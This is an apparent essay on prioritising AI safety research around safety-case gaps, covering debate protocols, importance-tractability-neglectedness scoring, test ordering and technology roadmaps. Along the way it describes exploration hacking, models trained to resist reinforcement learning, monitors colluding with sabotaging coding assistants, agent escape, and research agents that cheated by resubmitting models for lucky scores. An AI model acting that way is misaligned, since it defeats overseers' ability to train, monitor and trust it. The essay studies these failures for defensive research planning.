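Human judgement is a larger problem. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent learns to exploit systematic ones. Developers could compare people's judgements with the right answers in mathematics, but they may learn little from this about fields where nobody knows the right answers. The judge used in training is an AI simulation of human judges, so developers also have to show that the simulation is accurate and isn't scheming with the agent.

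The other blank box is for stability. Training only reaches an approximate equilibrium, so the agent's answers match a slightly disturbed version of M. The disturbance is harmless if small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *δ*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρδ*.

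For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn that conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof always fails, so *ρ* is 100. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to show that arguments about AI research are more like the drug example, and left the box blank.

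### Turning gaps into research questions

UK AISI's alignment team listed seven empirical and seven theoretical problems in its agenda. It asked to hear from machine learning researchers, complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists, among others. The last column below roughly matches these disciplines to the gaps.

| Gap | Experiments | Theory | Discipline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
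| Exploration | Train models to exploration hack on purpose; measure how much reward a model is passing up | Use learning theory to find contexts in which a model behaves badly | Machine learning, learning theory |
| Debate rules | Test the debate game with people and AI systems; find out whether obfuscated arguments arise in AI debates | Reduce how accurately a debater must estimate probabilities; define honesty separately from correctness | Complexity theory |
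| Stability | Test how small disturbances affect outcomes | Turn unstable arguments into stable ones; show that a debater who avoids deliberate mistakes needs less stability | Complexity theory |
| Human judgement | Design and test ways for people to judge subclaims | Find debate rules that withstand systematic human error | Cognitive science, game theory |
| Choice among good answers | Test ways to make a model choose randomly | Define "unexploitable search" | Game theory, machine learning |

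A request for code has many correct solutions, and a hostile model could choose one that makes a later attack easier. The team wants unexploitable search, a way to search for solutions that stops a model from using this freedom for its own ends.

The blank in the stability row could lead to quite different projects. Researchers can measure whether the premise is true, look for a way to make it true, or rewrite the argument with weaker assumptions. If they consider only measurement, they can miss the fix that takes the least work.

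Some projects don't depend on debate. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau said he hoped the same subproblems would still matter if another method of supervising advanced AI replaced debate. This seems right for exploration hacking, which could undermine almost any method that relies on reinforcement learning. It is less true of the theorems about particular debate rules.

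One subproblem, eliciting bad contexts, lets two groups work in parallel. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes an agent that behaves well in context A but in some sense "knows" about a related context B in which it would lie or insert a backdoor in code. The task is to find B, given A. In debate, B could be a transcript containing the counterargument that both debaters have been avoiding. If the search takes a lot of compute, developers could run it occasionally and use the results to train a model that needs less.

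Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of models, can work on the search without understanding the whole network. Debate theorists can assume that the search will supply the missing counterarguments and work out what debate achieves in that case. Their results will depend on that assumption, so if the search never works, the two lines of research won't together make a safety case.

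### Checking that a gap is well formed

A team can test a proposed gap by deleting the premise and checking whether the safety argument still works. Without exploration guarantees, the argument fails because the theorems may describe debaters very different from the ones the developers trained. The argument still works without stability, because the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind returns no answer when an argument is unstable, which makes the agent less useful but no less safe. Stability still deserves funding, since a developer is unlikely to adopt a protocol that seldom answers, but the team should know that this work improves usefulness rather than safety.

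The team should also be able to state what a researcher may assume while solving the problem. A commenter on the agenda doubted that this was possible for systematic human error. If a model of human judgement is detailed enough, he asked, "what error isn't systematic?" He thought the notion of systematic error would expand to cover the whole alignment problem, and that researchers should study how AI systems could safely learn it rather than try to formalise it before applying it.

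A team member replied with a smaller problem that a theorist could start on right away. Assuming that human judges are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, the task is to find debate rules that detect when someone could flip the answer by choosing which questions the judges get wrong, and that report uncertainty in those cases. The reply doesn't fully answer the commenter, because somebody still has to show that the fraction is small, which the team member conceded was a big assumption.

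The third check is whether researchers would recognise a negative result. They can confirm a bad context that a search finds by running the model and reading the output, but if the search finds nothing, the model might have no bad contexts or the search might be poor. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) partly fixes this by including ten models with known triggers for bad behaviour among its 715 tasks, so a method that finds no trigger in one of those models has clearly failed.

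Graham and colleagues also had to exclude successes that relied on gibberish. Someone with enough freedom over the input can make almost any model produce almost anything, so gibberish that leads to bad output is little evidence of what the model would do by itself. They therefore kept only results whose predictability was in the range of human writing, but some nonsense still got through. When the task was to make "rash" the likely description of a politician's healthcare plan, one method inserted nonsense about shingles and fever. They concluded that existing methods were not yet fluent or controllable enough for practical safety work. The search that theorists assume in the debate argument therefore does not exist yet.

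### What researchers have learned since

The protocol, then forthcoming, appeared in June 2025 as prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until a human judge settles the last one. Alice earns a reward only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to the error's size.

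This removes the advantage of obfuscation. In the example with the huge number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably choose a range that contains none, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument she can't support, even if Bob never finds the flaw.

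Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a *ρ*-stable argument with *d* levels, her expected reward in the game is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. They also prove that against any Alice, honest or not, some Bob can hold her average reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she gets right. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's reward whether training had worked, so this part of the argument does well on recognising negative results.

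The proof constructs a Bob whose size grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims this factor alone is over a billion, so *q* has to stay small. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, which nobody has. A developer therefore still has to hope that training finds him. The protocol helps a lot with the obfuscation gap but little with the exploration gap.

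The main theorem was also wrong at first. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others) instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and became co-authors. Their contribution is some evidence for the team's hope that stating a gap precisely would let outside specialists help, but the error is also a reason to treat a filled evidence box with caution, even when it contains a proof. Irving and others from the alignment team have since founded a nonprofit, Resolution, which argues that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when choosing directions for automated research, though this presumably applies only to correct proofs.

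Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result holds only on average over questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a new protocol with worst-case guarantees, under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that, roughly speaking, nobody can do better on a given problem without assuming more about human judgements. Further progress on the rules of debate may therefore depend on experiments with people.

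Those experiments have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges who didn't already know the answers, and found that debate helped only the humans correct themselves. This supports the premise about human judgement but casts doubt on the simulated judge, which has to respond to a debate as a person would. Training a model specifically to imitate human judges might help, but researchers would have to show that it does.

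Most of the favourable evidence for debate also comes from an easier problem than the one the agent poses. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues noted that debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text to read, but not when everybody had the same information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same criticism, that most positive findings come from experiments that deny the judge the reference material. Those experiments don't test whether debate helps a judge who has the material but can't follow superhuman research.

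In work on exploration, Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning. The models succeeded, although monitors detected these simple forms of resistance. Researchers now have examples to practise on, which was one of the team's seven empirical problems. But detecting resistance that researchers trained into a model is far from a guarantee that a more capable model isn't hiding resistance it developed itself.

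### Objections to starting from the argument

Since the main gaps were already known, the sketch mostly narrowed them. For instance, Buhl and colleagues don't need to define scheming, which is notoriously hard. If they trust the reward, they only have to show that the agent isn't giving up much of it.

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. On this view, breaking a claim down fails when its concepts are unclear. Researchers who are confused about honesty can't tell which subclaims would together establish honesty, and a neat diagram may keep them from noticing.

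The debate sketch is open to this objection. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, but somebody can be honest and wrong, or mislead people using only true statements. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study the second case in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater usually has several accurate ways to win and can convey something else to the judge through which one it chooses. Each choice may reveal very little, but the total amount conveyed can grow with the number of rounds. The verdict is still correct, so a safety case based only on verdicts would miss this kind of influence.

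The alignment team had partly anticipated this. Its list includes defining honesty and preventing a model from exploiting its freedom to choose among good answers. So people can notice an unclear concept while breaking a claim down and turn it into a project.

Researchers who break a claim into parts may not notice when the whole problem needs restating. Early debate theorists described the gap between the AI and the human judge as one of computing power. The AI could solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge could solve only problems that take a manageable amount of time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central instead. If that is right, some of the existing theory addresses a slightly different problem, and it is hard to see how researchers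 would discover this by working on one part at a time.

Safety engineers' worry about "paper safety" is more practical. Nancy Leveson of MIT has long warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and has urged engineers to look for ways in which it is unsafe. The notation that Buhl and colleagues use includes boxes called defeaters, which hold possible facts that would invalidate the argument. One of their defeaters is that a debater changes the meaning of a word halfway through. Defeaters are only a partial remedy, because Buhl and colleagues chose the ones for their own argument.

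The exploration branch shows a hint of this bias. Only a hunch supports the claim that exploration hacking is the main way for training to fail, and the team member who came to see it as a larger part of the problem called this "encouraging as it might be tractable". The claim may well be true, but because it is both convenient and unsupported, it is a good one to give to somebody who disagrees with it. A group that expects training to get stuck for ordinary reasons would have a motive to test the claim, and the test would supply some of the missing evidence.

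Premises that a team assumes are harder to catch, because they have no evidence box to fill. Buhl and colleagues name three threats from the datacentre: false research papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and the agent's escape. They work through only the first and assume that the datacentre is secure enough, so none of their 14 problems concerns isolation. This is a sensible division of labour for a team of alignment researchers. But isolation failed at OpenAI in 2026, and a funder who had taken its whole research list from the sketch would have funded no work on it. To avoid this, a team can give each assumption its own evidence box and leave it blank until somebody has tried to break the assumption.

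## Ranking the missing evidence

UK AISI's alignment team derived 14 problems from one sketch, and giving every assumption its own blank box would add more. A team that can work on only three has to choose among them. Funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, make the same kind of choice on a larger scale, between causes as different as malaria and nuclear war. Many of them use the ITN framework (importance, tractability and neglectedness), which Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

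### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The three factors overlap when a funder judges them informally. A problem may look easy because hardly anyone has tried it, so the funder counts the same fact twice. The careers charity 80,000 Hours avoids this in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* by defining each factor as a ratio.

| Factor | Definition |
| --- | --- |
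| Importance | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra £ |

Multiplying the three factors cancels both percentages and leaves the good done per extra pound. Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so each percent solved does 10. Suppose also that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem. If the field already spends £10m a year, an extra £1m is a 10% increase, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If the field spends £100m, the same £1m is a 1% increase, which solves 0.1% of the problem and does one unit.

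Problems differ so much that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. It adds the scores instead of multiplying them, calls the results extremely approximate, and recommends using them only to compare problems.

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework helps funders avoid crowded fields and hopeless problems. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists think it is very hard to prevent. A safety team that looks only at its argument could choose crowded or hopeless research, because the argument doesn't show who else is working on each premise or whether anyone is likely to succeed.

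One weakness is that people can change a problem's score by redefining the problem. As 80,000 Hours points out, "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. "Sabotage by coding assistants" would probably outscore "AI alignment" for the same reason.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay responding to 80,000 Hours, argues that its definitions give neglectedness too much weight. In the example above, the field with a tenth of the money scored ten times higher. That difference is right only if the same percentage increase in funding solves the same share of the problem at both funding levels, which means that returns diminish logarithmically. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually do, but allows that returns might increase when a field is very small. For example, a lone researcher studying how people judge AI debates may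 achieve little until somebody pays for software and a few hundred participants. When nobody works on a problem at all, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so the formula doesn't give a usable score. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1m unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Differences in importance and tractability can also cancel out. If one project is ten times as important and another is ten times as tractable, they get the same ITN score. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe this trade-off in the work of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, where a project on evaluating alignment is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated auditing, in which AI systems probe a model for bad behaviour, is very tractable, but they don't know whether it matters for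 existential safety. An evaluation that still worked on a model pretending to be aligned would be hugely important, but looks very intractable.

The team has found a few projects in between. In one, it builds honeypots (situations that tempt a model to sabotage something) from real deployment cases, so that the model is less likely to notice the test. Shah and Farquhar doubt that these would catch a very competent schemer, but think they might catch an early one.

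ITN also treats problems one at a time. 80,000 Hours says an importance score should ideally include the benefits for other problems, but its scoring table has no column for them. This omission matters a great deal in a safety argument, because filling one gap achieves nothing if another premise is false, though it may not matter much when comparing malaria with nuclear war. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, importance tends to decide which cause effective altruists choose, while arguments within a cause are mostly about tractability. The gaps in a safety case all serve the same top claim, so each gap's importance has to come from its place in the argument.

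### A worked example

Take the coding assistant again, this time with numbers, all of them invented. The argument that it will not get sabotaged code into the product now has four premises, and for the moment the company using it assumes that they are independent:

- A: The model cannot devise better sabotage than the red team (probability 0.3).
- B: The monitor, which is another AI model, will not collude with the assistant (0.6).
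- C: The monitor reads every change (0.9).
- D: Staff act on the monitor's alarms before the code ships (0.8).

The argument holds with probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.13. The assistant may be safer than that, since it might never attempt sabotage, but this argument wouldn't show it.

The company is considering two projects. It could spend £4m on a much better red team, which would raise A by 0.2, or £1m on software that blocks any code the monitor has flagged, which would raise D by 0.2. (That makes D certain, which is generous to the software.)

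| Project | Cost | Argument holds afterwards | Gain | Gain per £1m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better red team (A) | £4m | 0.216 | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| Automatic block (D) | £1m | 0.162 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The gain from a project is the change in the probability of its own premise multiplied by the probabilities of all the others. The same increase therefore produces the largest gain on the weakest premise, which is why the red team adds more in total. But the automatic block adds more per pound, so a company with £1m to spend should start with the block.

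This changes if A is much less likely. If A's probability is 0.05, the red team still adds 0.086, because its gain doesn't depend on A's starting probability. The block adds only 0.005, because making staff respond to alarms helps little if the model can almost certainly devise sabotage that the monitor has never faced. The red team is then worth four times as much per pound. The two projects are equally valuable per pound when A's probability is 0.2.

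Doing both projects raises the argument to 0.27, a gain of 0.140, while the separate gains add up to only 0.119. A funder who scores them separately will undervalue the pair. Similarly, if another laboratory is already developing better red teams and will share its methods, the company has less reason to pay for a better red team itself and more reason to pay for the automatic block. With A at 0.5, the block adds 0.054 instead of 0.032. A funder using ITN would see the first effect but miss the second.

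Suppose the company finds a second, independent argument that holds with probability 0.5, perhaps that engineers test every release thoroughly enough to find sabotaged code the monitor missed. The chance that at least one argument holds is 1 − (0.87 × 0.5), or about 0.56. Improving the first argument now helps only when the second fails, so every gain from improving it halves. The red team adds 0.043 and the automatic block 0.016. Their order stays the same, but raising the second argument's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.087, twice as much as the £4m red team.

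These calculations apply only to work that makes a premise more likely to be true. A study that only finds out whether A is true has a 30% chance of showing that it is and a 70% chance of showing that it isn't, so on average the probability of A stays at 0.3. Such a study is still worth doing if it stops the company from spending years on an argument that cannot work.

### Which premise to test first

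If one false premise ends the plan, the company should test the premises in the order that finds a failure at the lowest expected cost. Engineers face the same problem when they test a machine that needs every component to work. *Sequential testing of complex systems* (Ünlüyurt, 2004) reviews versions of it from manufacturing, telecommunications and AI. When the tests are independent, the best order starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to the probability that the component fails, and continues to the highest. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule to three researchers who discovered it separately between 1960 and 1969.

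Here are invented costs for the coding assistant, in units of £100,000.

| Premise | Cost of test | Probability of failure | Cost ÷ probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| A | 10 | 0.7 | 14.3 |
| D | 5 | 0.2 | 25 |

The company always pays for the test of B. It pays for C only if B passes, for A only if B and C both pass, and for D only if all three pass. The expected cost is 2 + (0.6 × 1) + (0.6 × 0.9 × 10) + (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 5) = 8.8. Testing in the order A, B, C, D would cost 11.6 on average, because the company would always pay for the most expensive test. Starting with the cheapest test and working up would cost 9.8.

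The rule follows from comparing the two possible orders of neighbouring tests X and Y. Doing X first costs, on average, X's price plus Y's price times the chance that X passes. Doing Y first costs, on average, Y's price plus X's price times the chance that Y passes. The first sum is smaller whenever X's price divided by its chance of failing is lower than Y's, so X should then go first. Any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair that the company could swap to save money.

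The premise most worth strengthening often shouldn't be tested first. A is the weakest premise, but it comes third because testing it is so expensive. Before spending £4m on a better red team, the company should spend £200,000 finding out whether the monitor colludes. If it does, the argument fails even with a better red team, though in practice the company might replace the monitor and carry on with the plan.

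The rule also assumes that tests are never wrong, but safety tests often miss problems. If testing A would expose a false premise only half the time, the chance that the test stops the plan falls from 0.7 to 0.35. A's ratio then rises to 28.6, which moves it to last place. It can therefore make sense to run a reliable test that needs few resources before a more resource-intensive test of a more doubtful premise.

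Agnetis and colleagues study how to schedule tests when there is a deadline and several tests can run at once. If each test takes six months, running them in the order B, C, A, D could take two years. Testing B and C together, then A and D together, would take at most one year, at an expected cost of 11.1. Running all four at once would take six months and cost 18. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, meeting a deadline is the only reason to run tests simultaneously.

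If the company needs only one of several arguments to work, it should test them in order of cost divided by probability of success, starting with the lowest, as Ünlüyurt (2025) explains in his follow-up review, *Sequential testing problem*.

### Correlated premises and made-up probabilities

The premises of a real safety argument are rarely independent. In the example, A and B both depend on how capable the model is. Suppose that any model too weak to outdo the red team is also too weak to arrange collusion with the monitor, so B is true whenever A is. The argument then holds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.22, up from 0.13. But work on B alone now adds nothing, because it helps only in cases where A is false and the argument fails anyway. Under independence, raising B's probability by 0.2 would have added 0.043.

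Correlation between arguments can have the opposite effect. The second argument, about testing each release, may also need staff to act on what the tests find, in which case it shares premise D with the first. Suppose it still has a 50% chance of holding overall. The chance that at least one argument holds falls slightly, to 0.55, because both fail if staff ignore the warnings. But making D certain now adds 0.137 to that chance, more than eight times the 0.016 it added when the arguments were independent. This makes blocking flagged code by far the best use of the money. Teams should therefore look for shared premises before they score anything.

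Correlation also makes the best testing order harder to compute. Ünlüyurt reports that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, but one method has an expected cost of at most four times the minimum. A team with four premises could check all 24 orders, but it would have more trouble estimating how strongly the premises are correlated.

A bigger worry is that the probabilities are guesses. A factory can estimate how often a component fails from its maintenance records, but nobody has records of how often monitors collude with coding assistants. Multiplying the guesses can make the result look more exact than it is. Few people could defend a guess of 0.9 against one of 0.95, but if an argument depends on ten independent premises, changing the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the probability that the argument holds from 0.35 to 0.60.

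Guesses can still be good enough to choose a project. The automatic block beats the red team as long as A is above 0.2, so two people who put A at 0.25 and 0.5 can agree on what to fund first. If one of them puts it at 0.1, the disagreement is worth settling before they spend £4m. Getting a close call wrong also makes little difference. If the company wrongly tests C before B, the expected cost rises only from 8.8 to 9.0.

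A more cautious team would choose the order with the lowest expected cost under the worst plausible probabilities. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) proves that, when all tests cost the same, an efficient method can find an order whose worst-case expected cost is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. This protects the team from bad guesses within the range it considered, but not from a premise that nobody wrote down, which is one reason to spend some money on research outside the list.

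People also have reasons to skew their estimates. Because the weakest premise gets priority, a researcher who wants funding for work on A benefits from giving A a low probability. A team could reduce this problem by asking people who won't do the work to estimate the probabilities.

### What AI research agents make cheaper

This kind of ranking depends partly on how much work each piece of evidence would take to produce, which is changing quickly because AI agents can now do some of the research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 on very different kinds of research.

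In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, each with three to five benchmarks to improve on. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier work, propose a training method, and train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. It then posted the score for the other agents to see and build on.

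The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the new method closed. A method that raised a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even a single benchmark. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and banned agents from training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

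On all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus GPU time, and one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

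The comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

The other study gave its agents a much less specific goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for GPUs to write a paper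 good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the results.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken GPU environments. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

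Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

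The two studies also set very different standards. Chen's agents had to beat a day's untested thinking, while Kirgis's had to satisfy people who had worked on the question for months. Still, both studies used the same model, and in the open-ended one it failed mainly by misjudging which results mattered and when to give up. A leaderboard supplies much of that judgement. I think these studies make it likely that gaps with a trustworthy score have become easier to work on relative to vague ones, though they can't show by how much.

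A precisely stated gap can still take agents a lot of work to close. The stability premise in the debate sketch has an exact mathematical definition, but no benchmark lets an agent check after half an hour whether it is getting closer. Chen's agents also relied on quick feedback, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of autonomous work.

Automated research may even be harmful where people have to judge the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, agents could produce alignment research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then wrongly believe that it had filled a gap, which is worse than knowing that the gap remains.

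A score can also mislead people. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the result scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the 65% was a Petri score, and the agent had been working to improve its Petri results. This makes it weaker evidence than the main experiments, which kept Petri out of the agents' search. A team that lets agents train against a benchmark needs different evidence for its safety case.

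Cheap agents will probably make the tractable projects that Shah and Farquhar describe even more tractable, but not more important. In the coding assistant example, C and D are mostly engineering. Even if agents made both certain, the argument would hold with a probability of only 0.18, because A and B would be as doubtful as before. Nearly all the remaining value would then lie in resolving the doubts about A and B, which is the work agents are worst at.

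Some of those gaps could move into the cheaper group if someone found a good way to score them. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and turns them into a realistic evaluation that the model is unlikely to recognise as a test. For premise B, that might mean collecting the first few cases in which a monitor seemed too lenient towards an assistant, and paying experts to work out which were collusion.

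## Putting the research on a timetable

A ranked list of gaps leaves out when each project has to start, which projects have to wait for others, and who will do the work. A technology roadmap includes these details in a dated plan that links goals to the technologies and research they need. Like backcasting, it works back from an endpoint, though the endpoint is usually a product with a delivery date. Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing (2020) reproduces an early Motorola roadmap that linked ten years of investment in technology to the company's plans for car radios.

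### Dates, dependencies and owners

*Collaborative technology roadmapping* (Phaal, Farrukh and Probert, 2004) says that the most flexible kind of roadmap is a chart with time along one side and several layers that link technologies and products to market needs. On a safety team's chart, the top layer could show the decisions that require a safety case, the middle layer the evidence for each premise, and the bottom layer the tools and people that produce the evidence. Anyone can then trace a decision down through the layers to see what evidence, tools and people must be in place first.

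Suppose the company will decide in 18 months whether to let its coding assistant work on its most sensitive code. The plan below uses invented durations, and its last column shows how long each task could slip without delaying the safety case.

| Task | Owner | Months | Has to wait for | Earliest finish (month) | Spare months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write sabotage tasks | Evaluators | 4 | Nothing | 4 | 3 |
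| Recruit and train a better red team | Security team | 9 | Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Measure how well the model sabotages code | Evaluators | 6 | Sabotage tasks | 10 | 3 |
| Test whether the monitor colludes | Alignment researchers | 5 | Sabotage tasks | 9 | 4 |
| Attack the monitor | Red team | 4 | Sabotage tasks, red team | 13 | 0 |
| Block flagged code automatically | Engineers | 2 | Nothing | 2 | 11 |
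| Write and dispute the safety case | Independent reviewers | 3 | Everything else | 16 | 0 |

The critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, is recruiting the red team, then attacking the monitor, then writing the safety case. It takes 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 months, which leaves the company two months to spare. If recruitment takes three months longer than planned, the company misses its decision date. The automatic block ranked above the red team on value per pound earlier, but the engineers could put off working on it for most of a year.

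The testing order recommended earlier has the company test the monitor for collusion before paying for the red team. If the company waits for that result before recruiting, it finishes in month 25, seven months after the decision. Waiting may still be right, but the company should know that it is giving up its deadline to save money.

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US national security lab, describes a procedure for making such plans. Its running example is an energy-efficient car. The planners first agree on what the product has to do and set targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. They then pick technology areas that could help, such as materials and engine controls, and set targets for each area. To reach 80 miles per gallon, for instance, the engine's computer might have to adjust a certain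 number of settings every few milliseconds, which determines how fast its processor must be. The planners then list technologies that could meet these targets, estimate when each will be ready, and recommend which to pursue. A larger group criticises the draft before anyone turns it into projects.

Phaal and colleagues describe a quicker way to start, called T-Plan. Its standard version has four workshops, covering the market, the product, the technology and finally the chart.

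Garcia and Bray insist on starting from a need, such as making a car more efficient, which lightweight composites are one way to meet. Planners who start from composites and look for uses produce what Garcia and Bray call an emerging technology roadmap. They forecast how a single technology will develop and expect that uses will turn up. In safety research, a bottom-up team that put dates on its next few projects would have a plan of this kind. It could be a good plan, but nobody could tell from it whether the evidence would arrive before a decision.

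Some of Garcia and Bray's other advice also suits safety research. A team pursuing several approaches at once should set dates in advance for choosing the best one or dropping one. The finished report should list any "show-stoppers", which would make the whole plan fail, and any areas the plan doesn't cover. They also warn that a technology that misses the early targets may be the only one that can meet the later ones. For example, human red teams might be good enough for this year's coding assistant but useless against one that is much better than people at sabotage. A team that considered only the next decision would then drop the slower method it would need later.

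They recommend writing scenarios when the need itself is uncertain. The car's planners might imagine an oil shock and a large new oil discovery, then see which technologies they would want in both. A safety team could do the same with one scenario in which models keep reasoning in readable text and another in which they stop. The team would put work that helps in both scenarios first and treat work that helps in only one as insurance.

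Garcia and Bray also want the people who will carry out a roadmap to lead it. In a company, that means the managers who allocate the money and staff. A safety roadmap that a research group writes alone may be sensible but still have no effect on when the company releases a model.

There is little evidence that roadmaps improve forecasts. Garcia and Bray argue from experience and do not compare companies that used roadmaps with companies that planned in other ways. According to the Institute for Manufacturing, the benefit organisations mention most often is better communication between departments. R&D Today, summarising another 2004 paper by Phaal and colleagues, calls roadmaps "deceptively simple" in format but hard to develop.

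### The semiconductor roadmap

Their main example comes from the US semiconductor industry. Chip makers competed on their designs but all needed better manufacturing technology, so they could plan that together. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, the planning culminated in a workshop in 1992. One target was to shrink the smallest features on a chip from 0.5 microns wide in 1992 to 0.1 microns in 2007, in three-year steps.

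Later editions also used colours to show how close the industry was to meeting each target. White meant companies could already manufacture a solution, yellow that they knew of one but couldn't yet manufacture it, and red that nobody knew of a manufacturable solution. In the row below, the first and last widths are the 1992 targets. The others are calculated as if each step shrank the features by the same proportion, and the colours are invented to show how the system worked.

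| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest feature (microns) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Colour | White | White | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |

Each three-year step multiplies the width by about 0.72 and the area by about 0.53, so nearly twice as many transistors fit on the same piece of silicon.

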